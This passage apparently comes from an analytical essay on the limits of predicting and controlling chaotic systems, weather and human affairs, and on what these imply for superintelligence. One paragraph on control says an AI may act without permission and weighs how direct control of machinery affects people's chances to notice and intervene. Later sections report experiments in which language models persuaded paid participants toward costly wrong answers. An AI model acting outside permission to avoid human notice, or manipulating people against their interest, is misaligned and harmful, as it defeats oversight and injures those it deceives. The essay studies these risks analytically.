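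A controller with a less demanding goal can need even fewer bits. *Control of chaos with minimal information transfer* (Kawan, 2020) studies controllers that only have to keep a chaotic system inside a region, not on a particular path. The minimum rate is at least the total instability minus the part that does not lead out of the region. In the three-disk game, the ball can go to either of two disks after each bounce, and either will do for a player who only wants to keep it in play. This choice accounts for up to one bit, which suggests that the minimum could fall from about 2.3 bits per bounce to about 1.3. If the region contains an attractor, a set of states towards which the system moves by itself, the controller may need no information at all.

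### Information and force

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, derived a more general bound, which covers any system and any controller. It uses entropy, the uncertainty about the system's state in bits, as a measure of disorder:

entropy removed with measurement ≤ most entropy removable without measurement + I

where I is the mutual information between the system's state and the controller. Each bit that the controller gathers can therefore reduce the disorder by at most one bit more than blind action could.

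Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller meant to turn it off can only flip the switch or leave it alone. Without a sensor, the controller can't improve the odds, and the uncertainty about the lamp's final state stays at one bit. A perfect sensor provides one bit of information, which lets the controller always turn the lamp off and so removes the whole bit of uncertainty. A sensor that is right 80% of the time provides only 0.28 bits. The lamp is then still on 20% of the time, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty.

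A strong enough action can replace information. If the lamp also has a button that turns it off whatever its state, pressing the button removes the whole bit of uncertainty without a sensor. Similarly, a rigid pendulum will stand upright on a pivot that vibrates fast enough, although nothing measures which way it leans. Poor observation therefore restricts a controller with weak actuators much more than one with strong ones.

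Acting on a chaotic system without measuring it lets disorder grow, on average. In the logistic map at r = 3.7825, errors grow about 1.5-fold per step when averaged over the whole motion, so Touchette and Lloyd's bound requires at least 0.59 bits of measurement per step. Near the target value, errors grow 1.78-fold per step, so the data-rate theorem requires 0.83 bits per step there. In Touchette and Lloyd's simulations, the OGY controller came close to their bound when the sensor only rounded its readings, but did clearly worse when random noise disturbed them.

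### What a controller still needs

Feedback control works only if measurements arrive before an error has grown too large to correct. For a stick with its weight at the top, a lean grows at a rate of √(g ÷ length), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. People take about 0.2 seconds to react. In that time the lean of a one-metre stick roughly doubles, while that of a pencil-length stick grows fivefold, as much as an error grows in a pinball bounce. That is why people can balance a broom but not a pencil. If a machine reacts in a hundredth of a second, the pencil's lean grows by only 8 percent, and correcting it takes little intelligence. The machine does need fast sensors and actuators, and fast thinking is no use without them. Fusion reactors hold hot, unstable plasma in place in a similar way, with magnets that respond within milliseconds.

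Actuators also have to be strong enough. If the magnet in the pinball game can shift the ball by at most 1 millimetre between bounces, it can keep an error of up to 0.25 millimetres from growing. That error reaches 1.25 millimetres at the next bounce, and the magnet brings it back to 0.25. A larger error grows faster than the magnet can reduce it, so the ball goes off course even if its position is measured exactly. Large systems may be unstable in many directions, and a controller needs enough measurement and force for each one. The atmosphere, which also has a finite prediction horizon, would be far harder to steer than a ball on a table.

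For most complex systems, the controller also lacks a good enough map of how the parts interact. Liu and Barabási noted in 2015 that existing maps covered less than 20 percent of the possible interactions between proteins in human cells. They add that controllers can solve many problems without knowing every detail, as the OGY method shows, so an incomplete map is less of an obstacle than a missing sensor or actuator.

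Finally, the controller needs permission to act, or the ability to act without it. Pinball players may not use magnets, and most machines have a sensor that ends the turn if someone tilts them. An AI system that only gives advice has to persuade people to make each correction, and they may refuse or act too slowly. One that controls machinery directly avoids that delay, but repeated corrections give people more chances to notice what it is doing and intervene.

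Heninger's calculation therefore sets an upper limit on skill only when a plan's success depends on the exact path of a chaotic system and nobody can correct the plan once it has begun. The calculation does not establish how many catastrophe scenarios contain such a step.

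## How far ahead the weather can be predicted

People have worked harder to predict the atmosphere than any other chaotic system. Its limit may be stricter than the one in pinball, where each thousandfold gain in precision lets us predict about four more bounces. Most meteorologists think that each similar gain in measuring the weather would extend forecasts by less than the one before, and that nobody can forecast a particular day's weather much more than two weeks ahead. AI systems now make some of the best forecasts, and experiments with them have reopened the question of whether this two-week limit exists.

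The intrinsic limit is how far ahead the weather could be predicted if measurements and models were almost perfect. The practical limit is how far ahead forecasters can predict it with the measurements and models they have.

### Lorenz's argument

Air moves on many scales at once, from gusts to weather systems thousands of kilometres across, and small motions change faster than large ones. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz used a simplified model of turbulence to show that forecast errors in the smallest motions grow quickly and spread to progressively larger ones. Better instruments confine the initial errors to smaller scales, but errors grow faster there, so each improvement extends the forecast by less than the one before.

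A short calculation shows why the total stays finite. In the kind of turbulence that aircraft have measured at scales below about 400 kilometres, the time an eddy takes to turn over grows with its size to the power of 2/3. Suppose that errors take about as long to spread to motions twice as large. Each step up the scales then takes 0.63 times as long as the step above it. If the last step, from 200 to 400 kilometres, takes one day, an error that starts at a vanishingly small scale reaches 400 kilometres after

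1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.63) = 2.7 days

The table compares this with a system in which every step takes a full day.

| Scale at which errors begin | Days to reach 400 km if every step takes one day | Days to reach 400 km if smaller steps are faster |
|---|---|---|
| 200 km | 1 | 1.0 |
| 100 km | 2 | 1.6 |
| 50 km | 3 | 2.0 |
| 12.5 km | 5 | 2.4 |
| 400 m | 10 | 2.7 |
| 40 cm | 20 | 2.7 |

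In the right-hand column, instruments that captured everything down to 40 centimetres would extend the forecast by only about six hours compared with instruments that captured everything down to 12.5 kilometres. At scales well above 400 kilometres, the turbulence follows a different rule, and each step takes about the same time. Errors would therefore spend most of the two weeks spreading through the largest weather systems.

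Detailed simulations have since shown the physical process by which small errors spread. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), describe three stages. Tiny errors first grow in rain and thunderclouds, and within 6 to 12 hours the simulated clouds no longer match the real ones. Waves and outflowing air then carry the errors away from the clouds. Finally, the errors grow within large weather systems until, after about two weeks, even planet-wide patterns are wrong. Selz and Craig use "butterfly effect" only for this spread from small scales to large ones and the resulting limit on how far ahead the weather can be predicted, although many people use it for any sensitivity to small changes.

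### The origin of the two-week figure

The two-week figure is older than Lorenz's argument. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. At that rate an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks. But a fixed doubling time does not imply a limit on prediction, because halving the initial error would always extend the forecast by another five days. Lorenz's model gave a reason for a limit but was poorly suited to estimating it, because it left out friction and the temperature contrasts that drive large storms, a weakness Lorenz later acknowledged.

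In *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), Zhang, Sun and colleagues used far better models than earlier estimates had. They measured how quickly almost identical simulations drifted apart in a European model with a 9-kilometre grid and an American one with a 3-kilometre grid. They concluded that mid-latitude forecasts would stay useful for about 15 days if errors in the starting state fell to a tenth of their present size. Penn State, where Zhang worked, said reliable forecasts at the time reached nine to ten days ahead, so the possible gain was about five days. Žagar and Szunyogh questioned the experiments. *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020) describes the five-day gain as the best case, which also requires a nearly perfect model.

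A tenfold improvement gains five days, which means that errors double about every day and a half. As with the coins, reducing random errors tenfold by averaging would take a hundred times as many observations.

Other estimates differ, partly because researchers disagree about when a forecast stops being useful.

| Estimate | Horizon | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Charney and colleagues, 1966 | About 14 days | Extrapolation from a five-day doubling time |
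| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | About 15 days | Starting errors cut to a tenth, nearly perfect model |
| Selz and Craig, 2026 | 12–13 days | Time for tiny errors to reach a quarter of their maximum, measured as wind variance |
| Simulations of 2018–2020 that Vonich and Hakim cite | 17 days in mid-latitudes, over 20 in the tropics | Time for tiny errors to stop growing |
| A 2015 study that Vonich and Hakim cite | About 23 days | Average of many forecasts, which cancels some random error |

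### AI weather forecasts

A conventional forecast starts from an estimate of the present state of the atmosphere and applies the equations of fluid motion. An AI weather model learns from past records how the state at one time leads to the state some hours later, and it forecasts further ahead by using its own output as the next input. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models have outperformed the best conventional ones at ranges of up to ten days and, once trained, run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster.

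The clearest recent gain is in hurricane forecasting. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that, on average for storms in 2023 and 2024, the company's model predicted a storm's path, strength and extent of winds three days ahead as accurately as earlier models did two days ahead. Google DeepMind equates this gain with a decade of ordinary progress. The model learned from nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and the records of almost 5,000 storms. It produces a 15-day forecast in under a minute, so forecasters can run a thousand slightly different versions and see how often a dangerous outcome occurs.

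DeepMind's model has also performed well when forecasting storms in real time. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, up to September 6 of the 2026 season, the model's five-day errors in storm position were up to 30 percent smaller than those of the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. On storm strength it was only level with them. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October the model correctly forecast that Hurricane Isaias would head for the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models at first pointed to Louisiana. By contrast, Lowry found that the European AI model's forecasts of storm strength were worse than a guess from long-run averages. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, from the European forecasting centre ECMWF, attributes this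 to a grid too coarse for a storm's core and to the training method. DeepMind's grid is about as coarse, at 28 kilometres, and Google DeepMind says that nobody fully understands why its forecasts of strength are nevertheless so good.

These results show that more could be inferred from existing records than conventional models had managed. They reveal little about the intrinsic limit, because three-day and five-day forecasts fall well within even the practical one. For weather in general, meteorologists often call a forecast useful as long as the departures it predicts from the seasonal average have a correlation of at least 0.6 with the actual departures. By that standard, Pangu-Weather, an AI model from the Chinese company Huawei, is useful for 9.3 days, about the range Penn State gave for conventional forecasts. Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) report in *Long-Rollout Stability in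 AI Weather Models* that AI models do well up to about 15 days but often become unstable when run for much longer.

Part of the remaining error may come from the starting data. In *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026) ran ten AI models of different designs from the same starting states on 30 dates. By the fifth day, the models shared about 60 percent of their error variance. Shared errors could come from a flawed starting state, from flaws in the records all the models learned from, or from weather that is truly unpredictable, and only errors of the last kind can't be reduced. Google's newest model, WeatherNext 3, addresses the data problem by taking in live satellite images and learning directly from weather stations, so it can issue a new forecast every hour. But Google acknowledges in *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global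 weather AI model* (2026) that the atmosphere will always be somewhat unpredictable.

### The estimate of 10³⁰ years

For decades, a calculation suggested that weather could not be forecast from past records alone because the records were too short. The obvious method is to find a past day whose weather closely resembles today's and see what happened next. Lorenz estimated in 1969 that good matches would take impractically long to occur. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that the method would need about 10³⁰ years of records.

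Invented figures show how such a number can arise. Suppose a match requires 33 independent features of the weather to agree, and each agrees on one day in ten. All 33 then agree on one day in 10³³, or about once in 3 × 10³⁰ years. Yet AI models learned to forecast from about 40 years of records, a period shorter by a factor of more than 10²⁸.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues give several reasons. The old method looks up the nearest match, whereas a neural network learns a smooth rule that also covers states it has never seen. The networks can also apply what they learn in one region to similar weather elsewhere, so they do not need the whole globe to match. The estimate may also have assumed too many independent features. Finally, the records are too coarse to include the small motions whose errors grow fastest.

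The 10³⁰ years were therefore a requirement of one method, not a limit on what anyone could infer from the records. A similar doubt applies to any claim that a superintelligence would need an impossible amount of data, unless the claim holds for every method, as the calculation for the two coins did. However, the 40 years of records were unusually rich. Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather in which a physics-based model fills the gaps between observations, so their training data already contained a good deal of human knowledge about the atmosphere.

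### Skill beyond 30 days, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim, at the University of Washington, have made the most direct challenge to the two-week limit. They asked whether any starting state would let an AI model forecast the real weather for much longer. They used a version of Google DeepMind's GraphCast model with a grid spacing of one degree, or about 110 kilometres at the equator.

They began with the ERA5 state for a given date, ran GraphCast two days ahead and compared the result with the actual weather. Using the same mathematics that trains neural networks, they calculated how to change each number in the starting state to reduce the error. They adjusted the state slightly, ran the forecast again and repeated this up to a hundred times. Then they extended the forecast by three days and continued, until the tuned state fitted two weeks of weather. They did this for 732 starting times,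 two for each day of 2020.

At ten days, the tuned forecasts had 86 percent less squared error than forecasts from the original states, so the typical error was about 63 percent smaller. All 732 forecasts improved, by at least 77 percent. For 61 of the dates, Vonich and Hakim tuned the starting states on 32 days of weather, using more precise arithmetic. By the usual correlation standard, those forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns stayed useful for 27.5 days, and they still showed some skill at 33 days.

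The tuning used the weather that the forecasts were supposed to predict, so nobody could have made these forecasts at the time. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this. They claim only that such starting states exist, and leave open whether anyone could find them in advance. Their data suggest that finding them would be hard. The average correction strengthened the circulation of air between the equator and the subtropics, which other evidence suggests ERA5 makes too weak. A forecaster could apply that correction every day, but it alone reduced the error by only 1 to 2 percent. Nearly all the gain came from changes specific to each date.

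The result could still bear on the intrinsic limit. GraphCast's grid is too coarse to represent individual thunderclouds. Vonich and Hakim argue that if errors at that scale always ruined the large-scale forecast within two weeks, no coarse starting state should lead to a good forecast of the real weather for a month. They infer that small-scale errors may affect the large scales only weakly.

But the tuning could adjust 10.8 million numbers for each forecast, so it may have produced changes that happened to cancel GraphCast's own mistakes and the later effects of the missing clouds. Chaos makes this easier, because a tiny change at the start can have a large later effect that improves the fit. Vonich and Hakim reply that the corrections were about as large as ordinary errors in weather data, that ten times as much tuning brought hardly any further gain, and that twelve cases with a different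 reconstruction of past weather gave similar results. These checks make a crude artefact unlikely, but they do not show that the tuned starting states were closer to the real atmosphere.

A more accurate starting state should help any good model. When Vonich and Hakim ran Pangu-Weather from the tuned states, its average improvement peaked at 21 percent on the fourth day, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast that day. Some Pangu forecasts became worse. The comparison somewhat understates the benefit of the tuned states, because Pangu could use only part of the information in them and needed it on a finer grid. Even so, the gap suggests that much of the tuning compensated for faults specific to GraphCast.

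Vonich and Hakim (2026) tested that explanation in a November follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*. They left the starting state alone and made small adjustments to GraphCast itself, again with knowledge of the later weather. Over ten days and 36 starting dates, this reduced the squared error by 76 percent, compared with 79 percent from tuning the starting state and 80 percent from doing both. If two such different corrections fit the weather about equally well, we cannot tell from a good fit which of them is right.

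They then checked each change to the starting state with Pangu-Weather, and accepted it only if it improved both models' forecasts. With this check, the new starting states alone reduced GraphCast's error by 31 percent instead of 79, and Pangu's by 21 percent instead of 14 (in ordinary, not squared, error). If errors double every day and a half, an error 21 to 31 percent smaller gives roughly half a day to a day of extra warning, and even that gain depended on hindsight.

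Vonich and Hakim also fitted a separate adjustment to GraphCast for each day of the forecast, which reduced the squared error by 87 percent. They acknowledge that such a flexible method may just be fitting the particular weather of those ten days. They write that this raises uncertainty about their earlier interpretation of the 30-day result as evidence for a longer intrinsic limit.

### AI models and the butterfly effect

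AI models may not reproduce the process that limits prediction, which is another reason to doubt what GraphCast can reveal about the limit. Selz and Craig tested six AI models by running each five times from starting states that differed by only a thousandth of the usual uncertainty in weather data. For comparison, they ran ICON, a physics-based model, with grid spacings from 2.5 to 80 kilometres.

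In the version of ICON with the finest grid, the differences, measured as variance in the wind, grew about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours. They grew mainly where it was raining, as the three-stage account predicts. None of the AI models reproduced all six signs of the butterfly effect that Selz and Craig looked for. Some showed no fast early growth. Others showed it only because of rounding errors and similar noise in the computer chips, and in two models it disappeared on a different type of processor.

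Selz and Craig also varied the size of the initial differences to see whether the prediction horizon would level off as they shrank.

| Model | Horizon as the initial differences shrink |
|---|---|
| ICON (20 to 80 km grids) | Levels off at 12–13 days |
| GraphCast, on graphics processors | Levels off at about 15 days, because of numerical noise |
| GraphCast on ordinary processors, NeuralGCM on graphics processors | Levels off at about 17 days, because of numerical noise |
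| FourCastNet on graphics processors, GenCast | Levels off slightly at the very end, with unclear significance |
| Pangu-Weather, Aurora, and FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on ordinary processors | Keeps growing, with no sign of a limit |

Selz and Craig conclude that conventional models are more reliable on this question. They think the AI models do worse because of their training data. The errors in the reconstructed weather used for training are a thousand times larger than the differences in the test, so the data contains no examples of how nearly identical states drift apart. Chen and colleagues examined four newer systems that produce a range of possible forecasts. Errors in these systems did spread from small scales to large ones, but the systems still reproduced the rapid early growth poorly.

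Hassanzadeh and colleagues link the missing butterfly effect to the models' accuracy. They used an artificial system devised by Lorenz, in which 8 slow variables represent large-scale weather and 256 fast ones represent small-scale motion. They trained 12 networks of the same design on data with different amounts of detail. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast those variables well and showed no butterfly effect. Training on everything produced something close to the effect, but made the forecasts about seven times worse. The coarse data hid the fast errors, but the networks still learned the average effect of small motions on large ones.

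Pangu-Weather showed a similar pattern. It consists of four networks that step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. With 24-hour steps, tiny errors grow slowly and forecasts stay useful for 9.3 days. With one-hour steps, tiny errors grow rapidly and forecasts stay useful for only 2.0 days. This evidence is weaker than the experiment with the artificial system, because the one-hour network takes 24 times as many steps and so has 24 times as many chances to add its own mistakes. It also produces more small-scale variation than is physically possible.

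Hassanzadeh and colleagues further showed how much the learned systems differ from real air by training networks to run the weather backwards. The networks recovered past states usefully for up to 6.5 days. A physics-based simulation run backwards breaks down almost at once, because it would have to restore details that friction and mixing erase. The networks could run backwards because the coarse data had left out most of those details.

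An AI model can therefore forecast well and still be a poor way to measure the intrinsic limit. In the simplified system it has learned, errors may grow more slowly than they do in the atmosphere. This helps the forecast because the model does not add false small-scale errors, but real clouds still disturb the real weather. Hassanzadeh and colleagues caution, however, that an AI model is not wrong merely because it disagrees with the standard picture of the butterfly effect, which relies heavily on conventional simulations with known faults.

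### How firm the intrinsic limit is

There is no serious doubt that the atmosphere is chaotic in the ordinary sense. Errors of the size forecasters now deal with double every one to two days, in both conventional and AI models. That alone makes a month-long forecast extremely difficult. If errors of every size doubled each day and a half, extending the horizon from 10 to 30 days would add about 13 doublings, so the starting state would have to be about 10,000 times more accurate. Achieving that by averaging out random errors would require 100 million times as many observations. The tuning experiments also suggest that long forecasts need very precise starting states, since ordinary 32-bit numbers were not precise enough to tune one on much more than 14 days of weather.

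The evidence for an absolute limit is good but indirect. It comes from Lorenz's argument and from simulations with several physics-based models, which mostly put the limit between 12 and 17 days in mid-latitudes. Nobody has observed this limit in the atmosphere. By one estimate, the butterfly effect becomes the main constraint on forecasts only when starting errors fall below about a tenth of their present size, and no measuring network comes close to that. The simulations also have gaps. Selz and Craig used a single starting date, and they could not do the long runs with their finest grid, the only one that represents large thunderclouds directly.

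Vonich and Hakim's 30-day result does not outweigh this evidence, especially now that they have qualified it themselves. It does make the exact figure of two weeks look less certain, at least for the largest weather patterns. A much stronger test would be to choose the starting states without later data and publish the forecasts in advance. If such forecasts regularly got the weather on particular days right three or four weeks ahead, the two-week ceiling would be wrong.

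A superintelligence could therefore probably extend forecasts of daily weather in mid-latitudes by at most about five days, and doing so would take much better measurements as well as better reasoning. Forecasts of averages can reach further ahead. Garg and colleagues point out that sea temperatures, soil moisture and snow cover change slowly and influence the weather for weeks or months. A forecaster who tracks them can say that next month will probably be wetter than usual in some region, but not on which days it will rain.

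## How far people and political events can be predicted

Society is harder to predict than the weather, partly because a forecast can change what people do. A forecast that a bank will fail can make its customers withdraw their money and so cause the failure, whereas a hurricane forecast does not change the hurricane's path. People also keep many of the deciding facts to themselves, and the most important political events, such as wars and coups, are rare. We cannot tell from these difficulties how close human forecasters already are to the limit of what can be predicted.

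### Private facts, rare events and reactions to forecasts

Only a few people may know of a leader's decision to invade until the orders go out, so outsiders have to infer it from traces such as troop movements. Yet access to secrets matters less than one might expect. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) describes a forecasting contest that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to run. Its best participants, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, predicted events more accurately than professional intelligence analysts who could read classified data. They also predicted events 300 days ahead better than other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. Most people had therefore inferred much less from public information than they could have.

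Rare events give forecasters little to learn from. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a nuclear war at 1 percent a year and another puts it at 0.1 percent. Bayesian updating on fifty years without a war multiplies the odds in favour of the lower figure by only about 1.6. Sotala adds that a weather forecaster soon finds out whether a forecast was right, while an intelligence analyst may never find out.

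A forecaster can sometimes allow for the way people react to a published forecast. Suppose a candidate would win 60 percent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but loses half a point for every point by which a published forecast exceeds 50, because complacent supporters stay at home. A published forecast of 60 percent would be wrong, because the candidate would get 55 percent, but a forecast of 56.7 percent would be right. The economist Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that such a forecast exists as long as small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the vote. There may be no correct forecast to publish if someone is trying to prove it wrong. For example, if a general always attacks through whichever of two mountain passes the published forecast doesn't name, every published forecast fails. A forecaster can avoid both problems by keeping the forecast secret.

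Some writers think that long-range political forecasting is impossible. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, whom Sotala quotes, ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Nobody could have observed the sex of those eggs in time, or known that it mattered. Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to assume that people are close to them.

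### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best-known test of how well anyone can predict individual lives is the Fragile Families Challenge, which the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues ran in 2017 and reported in 2020. It used a survey that had followed more than 4,200 American families since the birth of a child around 2000. Competitors received thousands of facts about each family, collected between the child's birth and age nine. They also received six outcomes from when the child was 15 for half of the families, and had to predict them for the rest. The outcomes were the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the household had experienced material hardship or eviction, and whether a parent had been laid off or had received job training.

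The 160 teams used methods from simple regression to machine learning, and none predicted any outcome well. Salganik and colleagues scored them by R², which is 0 for a forecaster who predicts the average for everyone and 1 for a perfect forecaster. The best scores were about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only 11 percent smaller than if the forecaster had predicted the average for everyone. A regression with four variables, three about the mother at the child's birth and one from when the child was nine, did almost as well as the best entries.

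Outcomes beyond those six were also hard to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes and trained up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 percent of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. For the median outcome, a regression on a single variable came within 0.01 of the chosen model's R².

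Some outcomes were much more predictable, including household income (0.53) and whether the child's biological parents were married to each other (0.63). The child's height reached 0.62, but the child's sex and height at nine alone predicted it as well as the best of the thousands of models. Cantrell and colleagues used only standard methods and half of the families, and they note that newer kinds of model might do better.

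### Where the errors come from

To find out what the algorithms had missed, 16 researchers interviewed 73 people in 40 of the surveyed families. Their paper, *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), divides the error into two parts:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Learning error arises because an algorithm has too few examples, or is too crude, to find the best rule for predicting outcomes from the recorded facts. A better reasoner can reduce it. Irreducible error would remain even with the best rule, because families with identical records can still turn out differently, and no one who has only those records can reduce it. It comes from events after the last interview, things the survey never asked about, and inaccurate answers. The researchers conclude that we should expect many life outcomes to be unpredictable even with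 complex algorithms and large datasets.

Nobody knows how large each part is. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024), which describes a similar contest to predict who will have children, notes that researchers have variously blamed the low scores on inherent unpredictability, incomplete theories of child development and too small a sample of families. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, emphasises the long gap between the data and the outcome, during which many unrecorded shocks can occur.

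Larger datasets reduce learning error, but with diminishing returns. Governments in the Netherlands and the Nordic countries keep registers covering millions of people, but Cantrell and colleagues report that studies of life outcomes, including some that used such registers, have typically found low predictability too. In one comparison they cite, a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than a large Dutch register did, mainly because the survey included a question about whether people intended to have children. A private fact can therefore be more useful for prediction than many public ones, and researchers can sometimes get it by asking. An AI system to which people confide their plans would have data that neither the Challenge nor the registers contained.

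### Narayanan and Kapoor's claim

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that irreducible error leaves little room to improve on human performance in some important tasks. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and have simple software tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interest.

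The claim is compatible with AI matching people and doing the same work faster and more cheaply. Only a clear and lasting lead over people would refute it. *ai is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, expects both predictions to fail. *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* accepts the prediction about forecasting but argues that it implies little about AI in general. It compares forecasting to Candy Land, a children's board game of pure luck, and argues that nobody concludes superintelligence would be unimportant because AI can't beat people at that game.

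### AI forecasters in live tournaments

The fairest comparisons of AI and human forecasters use questions about events that have not happened yet, because an AI model may have read about past ones. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs regular tournaments in which AI systems ("bots") and a team of ten professional forecasters answer the same questions. The bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. One question in spring 2026 was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

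The score compares the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what actually happened. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave the true answer a probability about 18 percent lower than the professionals did. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the latest figures for the ten best bots combined.

| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals |
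|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap between the professionals and the bots nearly closed between mid-2025 and spring 2026. The change since then is too small to distinguish from chance, and so is the professionals' remaining lead. Scores vary so much between questions that the true summer gap could be up to about six points in favor of either side. The best professionals are still ahead, with four of the ten beating every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

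Bots have done at least as well in an open contest, the Metaculus Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20 they held five of the top ten places in the unfinished summer cup, including first. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks their main advantage is speed, because an AI system can do a week of a forecaster's research in half an hour. One bot read election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia. Such research gets more information from public records but does not reveal what a leader has privately decided.

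ForecastBench, a rival test, gives similar results. On its scale, a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 50 and a perfect one scores 100. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives scores of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, had already reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute had earlier projected parity for November 2026, with a wide margin of error.

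This comparison is weaker than the one at Metaculus, because the superforecasters last took part in 2024 and answered different questions. The institute adjusts for difficulty but admits that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes the same objection, though Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions. ForecastBench also gives entrants the current price on prediction markets, where people bet on events, and an entrant can do well by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that, after allowing for the number of attempts, none of the 527 forecasters tested by August 11 had beaten that price.

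However, forecasts can be more accurate than market prices. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that did slightly worse than the market on 1,610 questions, but combining its forecasts with the market's gave better results than the market alone. The market prices therefore did not reflect some of the available information.

These scores don't show how much better forecasts could get. Someone who always gave a one-in-six chance that a fair die would land on six would score about 63 on ForecastBench's scale, and no intelligence could do better in the long run. The superforecasters' 68.9 could be close to the highest achievable score on ForecastBench's questions, or far below it. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, the blogger Scott Alexander expects an answer within a year or two. If people are already near the limit, AI scores will level off at or slightly above theirs.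 Otherwise, AI scores will keep rising. The results so far fit Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting claim and the opposite view equally well, because AI scores would have to match people's before far exceeding them.

A planner also needs to forecast what would happen if it took some action, which these tournaments seldom test. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions about a year ago, and that specialists still think they are weaker than the best people. Even a good conditional forecast may mislead a planner about what an action would cause. A party may be more likely to win when the economy is already bad, so a forecast of hard times after its victory does not mean that the victory would cause them. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are studying the difference between conditional forecasts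 and causal effects with a computer strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows, which is impossible with a real country.

Human and AI forecasters have also done badly at predicting AI progress. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 the best of them gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. The day after Alexander's article appeared, Alpöge released the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems. One miss is weak evidence, but Alexander says forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

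### Evidence on persuasion

Several large experiments have found AI models at least as persuasive as people. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated social and political questions with another person or with GPT-4, a model from 2023. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was more persuasive than a human debater 64 percent of the time, leaving out ties. Without those facts, it was about as persuasive as people.

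In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, while tailoring its arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

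Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that participants in an experiment lose nothing by changing an opinion. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing Narayanan and Kapoor's claim in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. Participants earned money for correct answers in a quiz while a persuader tried to influence them. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than people who were paid for success, even when the aim was to steer participants towards wrong answers that cost them money.

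Those participants lost little, and did not know they were acting against their own interest. Their ignorance hardly weakens the result as evidence about danger, because fraud victims don't know it either. The evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view is therefore stronger on persuasion than on forecasting, at least when little is at stake. Nobody has run a comparable experiment with high stakes, partly because it would be unethical. All three studies also used models that newer ones have far surpassed.

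### Average effects and quick feedback

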